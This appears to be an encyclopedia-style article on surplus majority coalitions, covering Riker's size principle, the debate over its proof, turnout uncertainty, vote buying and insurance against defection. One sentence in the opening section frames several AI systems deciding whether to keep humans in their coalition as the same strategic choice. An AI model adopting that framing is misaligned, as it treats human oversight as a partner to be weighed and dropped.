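# Surplus majority coalitions and why actors include partners they do not need

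## Winning coalitions and the case for leaving out extra partners

A surplus majority coalition, which political scientists also call an oversized coalition, has at least one partner it could still win without. The usual examples are multiparty cabinets that would keep their majority of seats if one party left. Wartime alliances and legislative majorities can also be oversized. Several AI systems of similar strength would face the same choice about including partners they do not need if they had to decide whether to keep humans in their coalition.

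In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the American political scientist William Riker used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to argue that rational actors build coalitions just large enough to win. He called this the size principle. The study of surplus coalitions starts from this argument, which implies that they should not form. Scholars explain why actors include extra partners anyway by citing uncertainty about who will stay, insurance against defection, the legitimacy that broad support brings, and aims that the partners share.

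### Weights, quotas and partners nobody needs

In game theory, a coalition is any subset of the actors who have to reach a decision. In *Coalitions*, a review of the field, Humphreys (2008) uses the word more narrowly to mean two or more actors bound by an agreement that an outside authority enforces. The difference matters when partners consider expelling one another.

Each member has a weight, which may be seats in a parliament, votes in a council, or force and resources elsewhere. The rules set a quota, the total weight needed to make a decision. A coalition that reaches the quota is winning, and everyone outside it forms a losing coalition. If neither side reaches the quota, both are blocking coalitions, and each can stop the other but cannot act itself.

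Suppose a parliament has 100 seats, of which party A holds 5, B 40, C 26, D 25 and E 4. A majority is 51, so B and C win with 66 seats, and A, D and E lose with 34. If the constitution required 67 votes, B and C would be one short and the other three could not win either, so both groups would be blocking.

*Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) defines a minimal winning coalition as a winning coalition that contains no other winning coalition, so it stops winning if any member leaves. The parliament has three: B+C with 66 seats, B+D with 65 and C+D with 51. Every winning coalition contains at least two of B, C and D, so A and E never make a difference. Even if both join B, the three have only 49 seats. The minimum winning coalition is the winning coalition with the smallest total weight, here C+D. Many writers, including Riker, use "minimum" for both ideas, which does no harm as long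 as all members have the same weight. When parties are unequal, the two can differ, as with B+C, which is minimal but has 15 more seats than C+D.

A member is pivotal if its joining or leaving changes whether the coalition wins. A party's share of seats is a poor guide to how often it is pivotal. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) gives the example of four parties with 47, 46, 5 and 2 seats and a quota of 51. Any two of the three larger parties can win together, so the party with 5 seats counts for as much as the party with 47, and no coalition needs the party with 2. One standard measure, which Riker discussed in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, is based on every possible order in which the members could join one at a time. It counts how often each member turns a losing group into a winning one. The five parties, A to E, can join in 120 orders. B, C and D are each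 pivotal in 40 of those orders, although their seat counts range from 25 to 40, and A and E are never pivotal.

A surplus partner is a member whose departure would leave the coalition still winning. In C+D+E, the surplus partner is E. In B+C+D, which has 91 seats, all three members are surplus partners because the coalition would still win if any one of them left, so nobody is pivotal. But only one can leave, because the remaining two need each other to win. A government that wants to dismiss one partner therefore has to choose which, and it would fall if it dismissed all its surplus partners at once. B, C and D are each surplus only while the other two stay, which gives them a bargaining position that E lacks because no coalition needs it to win.

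### Riker's theorem and the reasons behind it

Riker stated his theorem for a game with five features, which Damiani (2026) describes in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, a history of the book. The game has more than two players, because two players in pure conflict have nobody to combine with. It is zero-sum, meaning that whatever the winners gain, the losers lose. Players can make side payments, giving a partner something of value in return for joining. They are rational and have perfect information. Under these conditions, Riker wrote, "only minimum winning coalitions occur".

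Riker used several of these premises in a particular sense. He knew that politics is seldom pure conflict, and he limited the zero-sum premise to decisions that the losers would accept rather than leave the body. He thought elections and votes came close enough, as did disputes that the participants themselves experience as all-or-nothing. He counted money, promises on policy or later decisions, and even the threat of reprisal as side payments. The game theorist Martin Shubik, who refereed the manuscript for Yale University Press, objected that a threat is part of a player's strategy, not a payment. He also thought that much of the analysis would hold without the zero-sum premise.

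Riker rejected the textbook definition of a rational choice as one that reveals what the chooser prefers, because every choice would qualify. "What the rational political man wants, I believe, is to win," he wrote. He did not assume that everyone behaves this way, but thought it enough that institutions reward those who do and that many politicians act as agents for others who expect them to win.

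Riker derived a looser claim about real politics from the theorem. He held that in social situations resembling such a game, people build coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning" and no larger. The word "believe" relaxes the assumption of perfect information, and Riker accepted that coalition-makers who know less will aim for more partners. As Damiani points out, this wording also makes the claim harder to refute, because one can attribute any oversized coalition to someone's mistaken belief. Riker responded by looking at leaders who clearly know that they have more partners than they need. If the principle holds, they should be trying hard to get rid of some.

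Leftwich and Laws (2012), in *Riker in the Tropics*, describe two kinds of waste that come from including partners a coalition does not need. A leader has a limited fund of money, promises and favours, and whatever goes to an unneeded partner is lost. After the victory, that partner also takes a share of the spoils. Each new partner may also narrow the programme on which all of them agree.

Suppose that the parties in the five-party parliament divide the gains of office in proportion to seats.

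| Coalition | Seats | C's share | D's share | What others take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C+D | 51 | 51.0% | 49.0% | nothing |
| C+D+E | 55 | 47.3% | 45.5% | E 7.3% |
| A+C+D+E | 60 | 43.3% | 41.7% | A 8.3%, E 6.7% |
| B+C | 66 | 39.4% | out | B 60.6% |
| B+D | 65 | out | 38.5% | B 61.5% |

Adding E reduces C's and D's shares by between three and four percentage points each, and they gain nothing in return because they had already won. C and D also prefer each other to B, so the largest party ends up in opposition.

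The table supports two conclusions, one more secure than the other. The first is that C and D should leave out A and E, which holds however they divide the gains, provided that E wants some positive share. The second is that the winning pair should be C+D, the lightest one. This depends on the convention of dividing gains by seats, which anyone can break by offering side payments. B could offer D half the gains, more than the 49.0% D would get with C, and C could then outbid B. Humphreys makes the general point with a game in which any two of three players can divide a dollar. Whatever contract two of them sign, some pair can find a rival contract that both of its members prefer. Riker discussed unequal weights, but he worked out his equilibrium argument for members of equal weight, so it bears on the number of partners and much less on which of several minimal coalitions will form.

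In a zero-sum game, the case against extra partners is stronger than the table suggests, because the prize itself shrinks as the coalition grows. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, described a game by its characteristic function, which lists what each coalition can secure for itself whatever the other players do. Suppose that a player left alone loses an amount γ. In a zero-sum game of n equal players, a coalition of p members can then gain at most γ from each outsider, or (n − p)γ in total. Each recruit takes a share of the winnings and also leaves the coalition with one fewer player to win from. A coalition of all n players is worth zero because there are no outsiders left to lose.

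Riker's proof covered the possible shapes of the characteristic function. If larger winning coalitions are worth less, the members gain by expelling partners until they reach the smallest winning size. If all winning coalitions are worth the same, they still gain, because the same total goes to fewer people. The difficult case is when value rises with size before it falls. The reasoning rules out coalitions larger than the peak, but it does not obviously rule out growing to the peak. Riker and Peter Ordeshook dealt with rising values in a 1973 textbook, and Riker (1977), in *The Minimum Winning Coalition*, recalled that the book had labelled that step "organizational" rather than mathematical.

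Riker drew his evidence from American history. After the War of 1812 the Federalist Party all but disappeared, and the Democratic-Republicans became a coalition of nearly everyone. On his account, Andrew Jackson, who took office in 1829, inherited a following too broad to be worth much and tried to shrink it by driving some members out and provoking conflict with his opponents. Riker did not suppose that Jackson reasoned from a theorem, and he offered a politician's version of the thought: "As long as two conflicting interests remain in the party, neither can be satisfied." His clearest case was the contest of 1824–25, when the House of Representatives chose the president by a vote of 24 states. In Riker's reconstruction, John Quincy Adams came to control 9 states, Jackson 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay 4 each. Adams needed 13, so either of the two smaller blocs would be enough. He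 took Clay's, and Clay became Secretary of State. Because Riker chose these episodes to support his own theory, they show that leaders sometimes behave this way but give little evidence of how often.

### The dispute over the proof

Morgenstern had reviewed the manuscript for Princeton University Press and advised against publishing it, finding even its outline of game theory "full of misunderstandings and gaps". Shubik's report for Yale was kinder, though he praised the work's imagination more than its rigour. Nine years after publication, Butterworth (1971) attacked the theorem directly in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, presenting counter-examples and judging the principle "unsound in general".

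Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, a later chapter of the same history, describes the example that was central to the debate. Five identical players play a zero-sum game that any three of them can win.

| Winning coalition | Its value | Each member, if they split equally | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five players | 0 | 0 | none |
| Four players | 20 | 5 | −20 |
| Three players | 30 | 10 | −15 |

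By Riker's reasoning, three members of a four-member coalition should expel the fourth, since each of them would go from 5 to 10. But the fourth would fall from 5 to −15, so that player would be better off paying anything less than 20 to stay. Butterworth has this player offer 6 to each of the other three. The four members then receive 11, 11, 11 and −13, and the fifth player, outside the coalition, still receives −20. The three do better than the 10 that expulsion would bring, the fourth does better than −15, and no member wants to change the arrangement. The extra money comes from the fifth player, who loses 20 alone but would lose only 15 if the fourth were also expelled.

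Butterworth thus used one of Riker's own premises, side payments, to argue against his conclusion. Riker had assumed that coalition members want to drop any partner who lowers the coalition's total gains. That assumption fails if the partner can pay the others to let it stay. In the five-party parliament, E might ask for no ministry and no share of the gains, and even pay something, if opposition were painful enough. C's share would then not drop to 47.3%. Butterworth proposed a replacement, the maximum number of positive gainers principle, which limits how many players can gain, to three in this example. It does not fix the size of the coalition, because some members may be paying to be there.

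Riker (1971), in *Comment on Butterworth, "A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions"*, replied that payoffs of 11, 11 and 11 make a three-player coalition worth 33, when the rules of the game fix its worth at 30. This does not answer Butterworth's argument, because the three receive 33 only because a fourth player hands over part of it.

A better answer came from Kenneth Shepsle, an associate of Riker's. In *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, Shepsle (1974) argued that both sides had left their idea of rational play incomplete because neither had specified a solution, a rule for saying which outcomes of the game are stable. Without one, we cannot tell which size of coalition will last. He began with von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution, the stable set, which is a set of payoff divisions in which no division defeats another and every division outside the set is defeated by at least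 one inside it. For the five-player game, it contains every division in which three players get 10 each and the other two lose 30 between them, each losing between 10 and 20. Coalitions of three, four and five players can all support divisions in this set, so Riker's preferred solution does not determine the size of the coalition.

Shepsle then required each coalition that forms to receive at least its listed value. Under this condition, a coalition of four survives only at one extreme, where the fourth member loses 10 and the lone outsider loses 20. He tested that extreme with a method close to the bargaining set, a solution concept due to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, in which a player can object to a division by naming a better coalition and the player challenged must find a counter-offer. The extreme failed, leaving a coalition of three that shared its gains equally and two losers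 who shared their losses equally. This result favours Riker, though only for a five-player game. Shepsle was guarded, and thought that some forces push winning coalitions towards minimal size "but fail to keep them at that point".

In *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), a rejoinder to Butterworth, Shepsle noticed that a player facing a loss can do better than pay tribute by proposing a new coalition of three with two of the current winners. In Butterworth's division, the player who is getting −13 can offer two of the others 12 each and keep 6, which adds up to the 30 that any three can earn. All three gain, and the remaining member of the old coalition is left out. So although the bribe stops the other three from expelling the fourth member, that member can still lead a break-up.

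Frohlich (1975), in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*, asked in which games Butterworth's kind of bribe can work. His answer narrows the zero-sum premise, because Riker's conclusion holds only where the players left outside a minimum winning coalition gain nothing by combining. The five-player example fails this condition, since two losers would lose 20 each if they acted separately but only 30 in total if they combined. If they instead lost 40 in total either way, a coalition of three would be worth 40. A fourth member threatened with expulsion could then offer the others at most what would reduce his own payoff to −20, which is what he would get outside. The other three would be left with exactly 40, no more than they would get by expelling him, so the bribe would not work and the size principle would hold.

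Hardin (1976) reached the same limit in *Hollow Victory*. In a game of identical players, Riker's argument guarantees minimum winning coalitions if and only if every member of every losing coalition already receives the worst payoff he can be held to. Suppose a new member lowers the coalition's value by Δ. If he contributes more than Δ from his own payoff, the others are better off with him than without him, and he will do so whenever he would lose even more by being left out. In Butterworth's example, Δ is 10, the new member contributes 13, and he would lose 15 if excluded. In one of Hardin's own examples, three members receive 26 each and the fourth receives −28. The three would be worse off if they evicted him, even though the coalition would have a higher total value without him.

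Hardin also doubted that real bodies resemble these games. Riker's proof treats the players as interchangeable, so that only a coalition's size matters. Legislators are not interchangeable, and Shepsle had remarked that a majority without the right committee members usually fails to win, whatever its size. Hardin observed that without this symmetry, the characteristic function for a body like the United States Senate needs about 10³⁰ values, one for each group that could be formed from the 100 senators. He concluded that neither Riker's principle nor Butterworth's seems to apply to large bodies, and added that roll-call votes in the House of Representatives overwhelmingly violate the size principle.

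A general proof came in an unpublished 1975 paper by Richard McKelvey, a former student of Riker's, and Richard D. Smith. They agreed with Shepsle that the debate had lacked a solution concept, but corrected his treatment of the bargaining set by requiring the player who objects and the player who answers to belong to the same coalition. They then added a premise called coalitional rationality, which requires that every smaller group within any coalition that forms receive at least what it could earn alone. Four players sharing 20 cannot meet this condition when each of the four possible trios could earn 30. The trios' shares would have to add up to at least 120, but each player belongs to three trios, so they add up to only 60. Bribes inside the coalition cannot close the gap because they only redistribute the 20.

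According to Damiani, the two theorems cover wide classes of games. The first applies to games of identical players with decreasing returns, where adding a player to a minimum winning coalition brings in less than the average member's share. In these games, any winning coalition that satisfies the new premise is minimal. The second applies to simple games, in which a coalition either wins or does not, as in a parliamentary vote. In these, a winning coalition that satisfies the premise is either minimal or contains members who would do just as well outside it.

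The five-party parliament is a simple game, and both kinds of surplus coalition in it fit the result. Let winning be worth 1. In C+D+E, C and D could win alone, so they must receive the whole 1 between them, and E gets nothing. E may still join the coalition, but has no reason to. In B+C+D, each of the three pairs could win alone, so each pair must receive at least 1, and the three pairs' shares must add up to at least 3. But each party belongs to two pairs, so adding the pairs' shares counts the 1 twice and gives only 2. However the parties divide the gains, some pair could do better by excluding the third party.

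This proof establishes the size principle only as a conditional statement, and the conclusion depends mostly on the new premise. The premise is that any group of partners who could do better alone is free to leave and take its full value along. Partners are not in that position if they are bound by an enforceable agreement or expect a rival to make the next offer. Shepsle, to whom McKelvey had described the result, called the size principle an immediate consequence of it. Aumann and Maschler had imposed the same premise in their early work on the bargaining set, and later writers relaxed it. Riker himself turned to the bargaining set in 1977 and thanked Smith for pointing out its relevance.

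Minimal coalitions remained the standard expectation for two more decades. *Buying supermajorities* (1996) reported that they were a key prediction or an essential assumption of virtually all formal models of coalition formation, then showed that a larger majority can be cheaper to buy. Yet surplus cabinets are about as common as minimal winning ones, which suggests that parties have other reasons to give ministries to partners they do not need for a majority.

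## Uncertainty about partners' weight and reliability

Riker himself said that leaders may recruit partners they do not need for a majority because they often do not know how much support they have. They may not know a partner's weight, as with an ally whose army has not fought for years. They may know its weight but not whether it will turn up when needed. Or they may not know what it privately wants, and so what it will demand for its support. Each kind of uncertainty can make a larger coalition sensible, but in a different way.

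### Riker's information effect

Riker argued that imperfect information leads "not-yet-winning coalitions to seek more additions than they need to win". His example, which Damiani describes in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, has 101 players, so 51 votes win. Two blocs, S and T, have 48 loyal members each, and five single players belong to neither. Each bloc needs three of the singles, but neither knows what the singles will do. S has more money to spend than T, and Riker argued that it should use this advantage to approach four or five singles, because it cannot count on any three to accept.

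Riker's information effect is the general hypothesis that the less leaders know, the larger the coalitions they try to form, and the more often the winning coalition exceeds the minimum size. He thought this might help explain critical elections, when voters form new alignments and leaders know less about who supports them.

Damiani points out that Riker never turned the example into a mathematical model, and that S could instead spend its extra money on a better offer to just three singles. This gap is serious because paying more partners and paying the same partners more both reduce the risk of losing, and Riker did not show when the first is cheaper.

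### When an extra partner is worth its price

In 1975 David Koehler modelled coalitions whose members may not all vote. If some supporters are likely to be missing, a leader who wants to win a majority vote needs promises of support from more than a majority. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) lists Koehler's paper among those that predict supermajorities, in contrast to the early theories of minimal winning coalitions.

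An extra partner is worth adding for the leader when the rise in the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the partner's price. Suppose all 48 members of S always vote, and each single player S recruits turns up with probability 0.9, independently of the others. S needs three votes from its recruits to win. The prize is worth 100, and S pays each recruit 10 in advance.

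| Recruits | Chance that at least three turn up | Value added by the last recruit | Price of the last recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | | |
| 4 | 94.8% | 21.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 4.4 | 10 |

S shouldrecruit a fourth partner but not a fifth. The fourth is surplus if the other three all turn up, because S would have 51 votes without it. But in about 22% of votes, exactly two of those three turn up and the fourth does too, which makes it pivotal. The fifth is pivotal much less often, because two of the other four would have to be missing.

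*Uncertain participation* (Bayer and Mágó, 2026) builds a general theory on the same idea. It defines a coalition's effective value as the average worth of the subsets of its members that might take part. Three recruits give S an effective value of 72.9, although the prize is 100.

If S can recruit as many singles as it likes, the best number depends on how reliable they are.

| Chance that each recruit turns up | Best number of recruits | Chance of winning | Expected gain after paying them |
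|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 100% | 70.0 |
| 90% | 4 | 94.8% | 54.8 |
| 70% | 5 | 83.7% | 33.7 |
| 50% | 7 | 77.3% | 7.3 |
| 40% | none | | |

As reliability falls to 50%, S recruits more people, as Riker's hypothesis predicts. At 40%, every possible coalition costs more than it can expect to win, so S does better not to form one.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that recruits miss votes independently. If instead a single cause, such as a strike or a storm, kept all of them away one time in ten, S would win 90% of the time with three, four or five recruits, so the fourth and fifth would not improve its chances.

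A recruit's chance of turning up may also depend on the size of the coalition. In a study of legislators who miss votes, Brown and Goodliffe (2017) note that, under some theories of elections, more people take part when the result will be close or the stakes are high. If three recruits knew that S needed all of them, each might turn up 97% of the time, which would give S a 91.3% chance of winning. If adding a fourth lowered each recruit's chance of turning up to 90%, S's chance of winning would rise only to 94.8%, and the fourth would no longer be worth 10. Brown and Goodliffe contrast these theories with the political scientist David Mayhew's argument that legislators care more about the positions they take, in which case closeness would matter less.

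A leader can also hold spare votes in reserve. King and Zeckhauser's *Congressional Vote Options* describes "if you need me" pledges in the United States Congress, which commit a member to vote with a leader only if that vote is needed to win. The leader gives the member something for the pledge and something more if he calls it in. In one story from the 1950s, Leo O'Brien, a congressman from Albany, promised Speaker Sam Rayburn his vote on an offshore oil bill and then had second thoughts. Rayburn told him to sit in the front row and wait for a sign that he was free to vote as his district wanted. O'Brien found thirteen other members sitting there for the same reason.

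When leaders hold pledged votes in reserve, the recorded vote is a poor measure of the coalition they have assembled. In 1995 supporters of funding for the B-2 bomber won by 213 to 210, and Norm Dicks, who led them, said he had held six or seven more votes in reserve. Leaders call in pledges when they will bring victory and release them when they will not, so there should be many narrow wins, few narrow losses, and losses that are larger on average than wins. King and Zeckhauser found this pattern in important votes from 1975 to 2001 and in other votes from 1999 and 2000. They accept in *Congressional Vote Options* that other factors may contribute, including committees' power to decide which bills reach a vote.

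A leader who can wait until the count is almost known, and then release the partners who aren't needed, has little need for surplus votes. A prime minister who hands out ministries before the first vote cannot do this. If uncertainty about turnout explains surplus coalitions, they should be more common where leaders must commit to partners early.

### Partners whose preferences are private

A member who turns up may still vote no. Louis-Sidois and Musolff study a buyer who wants a committee to pass a proposal that its members dislike. Only the members themselves know how much they each dislike it. The buyer publicly offers bribes, meaning any reward for a yes vote, and the members then vote simultaneously. The buyer wants the cheapest set of offers that guarantees the proposal will pass.

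Suppose a proposal needs the votes of two of three members, and each member's dislike of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the buyer approaches only two members, each will decide the outcome whenever the other votes yes. Either may dislike the proposal by almost 1, so the buyer has to offer each of them 1, for a total of 2.

If the buyer offers all three members the same bribe, a member's yes vote changes the outcome only when exactly one of the other two votes yes. He therefore weighs the bribe against his dislike of the proposal multiplied by the chance that his vote decides the outcome.

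Suppose each member votes yes if his dislike is below some cutoff v. The chance that exactly one of the other two votes yes is 2v(1 − v), so a member at the cutoff has an expected loss of 2v²(1 − v) from voting yes. This loss is largest at v = 2/3, where it equals 8/27, or about 0.30. If the buyer offers slightly more than that, a member at any cutoff would gain by accepting, so no cutoff is stable and all three members accept. The buyer pays about 0.89 in total, less than half the cost of bribing two.

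Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove a general version for bribes of equal size. If a proposal needs m votes from a committee of n members, the cheapest way to guarantee that it passes is to bribe at least 1.5m − 1 of them, or all n if n is smaller. In a body of 101 that decides by simple majority, the buyer should bribe at least 76 members to secure 51 votes. For large committees, the minimum is about 50% more than the number of votes required. Each extra bribe makes any one member's vote less likely to be decisive, so every member accepts a smaller bribe, but the buyer also has one more person to pay. The buyer should bribe more members when they differ more in how much they dislike the proposal. If their dislike is spread evenly from 0 to 1, it is cheapest to bribe everyone.

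In this model, extra members make each member's refusal less likely to matter, which lowers the price of every vote. They are not needed to cover for absences, because everyone who receives an offer votes yes. Adding members cannot lower the price under a unanimity rule, where any member can block the proposal and the buyer must pay each of them the highest price. It also does not work on legislators who dislike casting the vote itself, whatever the outcome, because their chance of being pivotal does not affect their decision.

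Bribing everyone works only if the members are also unsure of one another. Suppose all three are known to dislike the proposal by exactly 1/2. If they all behave alike, a bribe just above 1/4 to each is enough. But they could settle into different roles, with one accepting and two refusing. Each refuser would then be pivotal, and 1/4 would not make up for a loss of 1/2. To be certain of winning, the buyer has to pay 1/2 each to two members, a bare majority. When dislikes are private and vary at least as widely as in the first example, no member can rely on the others to keep to such roles, so bribing everyone works.

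Tyutin and Zaporozhets (2017), in *On Legislative Lobbying under Political Uncertainty*, model a lobby that buys votes and can accept some risk of losing. The lobby can then choose between raising each offer and making more offers, the choice that Riker had left open. They find that when the prize is small, the lobby makes low offers to every legislator. As the prize grows, it spends more in total but on fewer legislators, until it pays a bare majority enough to be certain of their votes. By contrast, under the simple rule above, where a partner's price is fixed, a larger prize can only favour including more partners.

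Tyutin and Zaporozhets's result for large prizes is hard to reconcile with that of Louis-Sidois and Musolff, who find that a bare majority is an expensive way to buy certainty. The difference seems to arise because, when the lobby approaches more than a bare majority, Tyutin and Zaporozhets consider only outcomes in which some members may still refuse. They leave out the slightly higher offer that everyone would accept, which in the three-member example is the plan that costs 0.89. Their finding that small prizes favour many cheap offers is less vulnerable to this problem.

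### What is left to be unsure about

Parliaments publish their seat counts, so parties forming a government know exactly how much weight each partner has. In the five-party parliament, C and D know that they have 51 seats between them, but not whether all 51 members will attend and vote with their parties. If each member does so 99% of the time, independently of the others, and a decision requires 51 votes, C+D wins only about 60% of the time. Adding E's 4 seats raises this to more than 99.9%. E is therefore valuable when a few members might not vote as expected, even though it is never pivotal when they all do.

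But this argument is for spare seats, which a coalition can have without a surplus partner. B+C has 66 seats and could lose 15 members' votes and keep its majority, yet it needs both parties. Doubts about individual members therefore explain surplus partners only where the alternative is a thin majority, and they explain less where party discipline is strong. E would also not help if D deserted, because C and E together have only 30 seats.

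A party may still not know what its potential partners want after the seats have been counted. Party C may not know how little Party D would accept, or whether D will join at all, so it may negotiate with more parties than it needs. But once C and D have signed an agreement, C knows that it has a majority and can stop talking to the others. This uncertainty explains extra offers during negotiations better than it explains extra ministers who stay in office for years.

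The objection that uncertainty can excuse a coalition of any size is strong when the only evidence that leaders were unsure is the size of the coalition they formed. Researchers can answer it by measuring uncertainty separately and checking whether there was enough to justify the extra partners. If winning is worth 100 and each recruit must receive 10, a fourth recruit is worth adding only if recruits turn up less than about 96% of the time, and a fifth only if they turn up less than about 83% of the time. If attendance records show that recruits turn up 98% of the time, doubts about turnout cannot explain adding either one. The test also requires an estimate of how much each partner must be given, because almost any doubt can justify adding a partner who requires very little.

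*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which three players bargained under majority rule, so a proposer needed only one partner and would ideally choose a weak one. The experimenters varied how much the players knew about who would make later proposals, and so how easily they could predict each other's bargaining power. Outcomes became more equal as the game became more complex, apparently because proposers found it harder to identify and exploit players who thought themselves weak. A concern for fairness could help explain why proposers did not take more, but not why the outcomes changed with the information. The greater equality is only indirect evidence for Riker's prediction about coalition size, because two players can share equally between themselves and leave out the third.

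## Insurance against defection and rival offers

Even a leader who knows how many votes each partner controls and what it wants can lose a majority after the coalition has formed. A partner may threaten to leave unless it gets more. It may get what it was promised and then stop supporting what the others were promised. Or an opponent may win it over with a better offer. Extra members can protect the leader in each case, but how many are needed, what kind of partner helps and how much the leader must concede to them depend on which threat the leader faces.

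### Partners who threaten to leave

In a minimal winning coalition, any partner can bring down the government by leaving. The political scientist Gregory Luebbert wrote in 1986 that this permits "a kind of blackmail" of the leading party, which must make concessions or renegotiate the whole agreement whenever one partner is dissatisfied. His remedy was to include unnecessary parties so that no single departure could end the government.

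An extra partner insures a government against a defection only if it has enough seats to preserve the majority when another partner leaves. In the five-party parliament, a government of B and C has 66 seats and falls if C leaves. If D joins, B can lose either partner and carry on with the other. Adding E instead would not help, because B and E together have only 44 seats.

Crombez (1994) built a formal model of this idea in *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*. Three parties, none with a majority, each want ministries and a policy close to their own position. The largest party proposes a government first. If the others reject the proposal, the largest party will probably get another chance. If a government takes office and then collapses, each party's chance of making the final proposal equals its share of the seats.

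A small party has better prospects if it joins a two-party government and brings it down than if it refuses to join. Suppose three parties have 40%, 33.3% and 26.7% of the seats. The smallest has a 13.3% chance of making the next proposal if it refuses to join, and a 26.7% chance if it joins and the government collapses. To keep it in a two-party coalition, the largest party must offer it as much as it could expect from walking out.

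When both smaller parties are in the government, neither gains by walking out. Before the vote of no confidence, the largest party can reshuffle the cabinet with the partner that stays, and the one that left goes into opposition. The largest party therefore needs to offer each partner only what it could have expected from refusing at the start. Crombez describes the partners' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each would gain if the other left, because it would become indispensable, but neither wants to leave, so both stay and get less.

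The largest party must choose between one partner that demands more ministries and two that each demand fewer. Suppose parties care only about ministries, and whoever makes the final proposal can keep them all because the alternative is a caretaker government worth nothing to anyone. To keep only the smallest party, the largest must then give up 26.7% of the ministries. To keep both, it must give each partner half that partner's seat share, or 30% in total, so it retains slightly more ministries in the minimal coalition. The gap closes as the largest party shrinks but does not reverse, and with three equal parties, either plan would require giving up a third of the ministries.

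When the largest of three parties is far from the centre, the two smaller parties are closer to each other, so the smallest can expect a tolerable policy even if the second-largest forms the next government. The smallest party therefore has less to fear from a collapse and demands more to stay. Crombez predicts surplus coalitions when the largest party is small and far from the centre, minimal winning coalitions in between, and minority governments when it is large and central. In the last case, the parties supporting the government would do so badly in a new contest to form one that they accept having no ministries.

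Luebbert had expected almost the opposite, that surplus cabinets would form where one party, usually a central one, dominated the system and did not want to depend on a single supporter. Both arguments start from a fear of blackmail, but in Crombez's model a dominant party has little to fear because its partners have poor alternatives. Crombez found his predicted pattern among 184 governments, while Volden and Carrubba (2004), in *The Formation of Oversized Coalitions in Parliamentary Democracies*, found mixed support for it in 24 countries.

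The model assumes that the largest party can act before the government falls. If the two smaller parties could agree on a government first, the largest party's threat to carry on without one of them would not be credible. Crombez also notes that the result may change if both partners can withdraw simultaneously. In B+C+D, for instance, C and D could leave together and govern without B. Adding D protects B from C, but the cabinet then contains both members of a coalition that could replace B.

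Surplus partners may also make defection on particular votes more common. According to Tuttnauer's *Supersize me*, which considers the junior partners' side of the bargain, an oversized coalition lets a party keep its ministers while its backbenchers occasionally vote against the government, because the government can survive without their votes. Some of the rebellions that a surplus coalition withstands might therefore not have happened in a smaller one.

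### Partners who already have what they wanted

A partner can also do damage by failing to keep its side of a bargain, even if it never leaves or demands anything. This danger is clearest in a legislature that funds local projects, where each member wants money for his own district and would rather not pay for anyone else's.

Weingast (1979), in *A rational choice perspective on congressional norms*, set out to explain why studies of the United States Congress found coalitions of nearly all members when theories predicted bare majorities. To illustrate his explanation, suppose nine districts each have a possible project that would bring the district a benefit of 3 and cost 2, with all nine sharing the cost of every project equally. A bill for a single project would fail because the other eight districts would pay for it and get nothing.

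Suppose nine legislators each want a project that costs 2 and brings their own district 3 in benefits, and all districts share the cost equally. A majority of five can pass just their own projects. The total cost is then 10, so every district pays 1.11. The five included districts each gain a net 1.89, and the other four each lose 1.11. If every group of five is equally likely to form, a district has a 5/9 chance of being included, and its expected gain is about 0.56. If all nine projects pass, the total cost is 18, each district pays 2, and each gains 1 for certain. Legislators who do not know which majority will form should therefore prefer a norm of including everyone, known as universalism.

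The average is higher under the norm because each project produces a net benefit of 1, and the norm funds nine projects instead of five. Removing the risk of exclusion is a separate advantage. The argument fails when projects cost more than they are worth. If each cost 4 instead of 2, universalism would leave every district worse off by 1, compared with an expected loss of 0.56 under a random majority. Five districts that passed only their own projects would still gain 0.78 each, but legislators choosing a rule in advance would do better to have no projects.

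Even when projects are worthwhile, the agreement is hard to keep once legislators know who can form a majority. Any five of the nine could raise their gain from 1 to 1.89 by dropping the other four. Weingast's comparison explains why legislators would want universalism beforehand, but they need a further reason to keep to it afterwards.

Carrubba and Volden (2000), in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, modelled this conflict between what legislators want before and after a coalition forms. In their model, members trade votes and the chamber chooses its own voting rule. They found that a chamber that looks ahead will almost never choose rules that guarantee either a bare majority or a coalition of everyone. Coalitions of any size in between can form, but they will be "minimally necessary", meaning just large enough to sustain cooperation.

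The nine-district example shows how an extra member can make a bargain last. Suppose five legislators promise to support one another's projects, and the chamber votes on the projects one at a time. By the fifth vote, the other four already have their projects. Each would save 0.22, a ninth of the cost, by voting against the last project, which needs all five votes to pass. The fifth legislator can foresee this and has no reason to support the fourth project. The same reasoning applies to every earlier vote, so if all five think this far ahead, no project passes.

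With six members in the agreement, the other five can still pass the project if one votes no. No member can save money by breaking the agreement alone, so even a small penalty, such as a reputation for bad faith, can keep all six voting yes. Louis-Sidois and Musolff describe Carrubba and Volden's mechanism in these terms, with the larger coalition ensuring that no member can stop the others' bills.

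The sixth project raises each district's share of the total cost from 1.11 to 1.33. The original five members therefore gain 1.67 each instead of 1.89, but a five-member agreement would have collapsed and given them nothing. Adding a seventh member would reduce the gain to 1.44, which is worth accepting only if two legislators might break their promises together. The members therefore have reason to include more than a majority but far fewer than nine.

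Putting all five projects into one bill would remove the need for a sixth member, because no member could secure their own project and then vote against the others. A cabinet can rarely do this with a programme that takes years to pass. The mechanism should therefore matter most where partners receive their benefits at different times and cannot bind one another to later votes. When Volden and Carrubba compared five theories of oversized governments, the evidence favoured this one.

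### Rivals who bid last

The legislators in these bargains defect to save their own money. They may also defect because a rival buyer pays them to, so a buyer who expects rival offers has to consider how much it would cost to break up the coalition. In *Buying supermajorities*, Tim Groseclose and James Snyder showed that a coalition with extra members can be both safer and cheaper than one without them.

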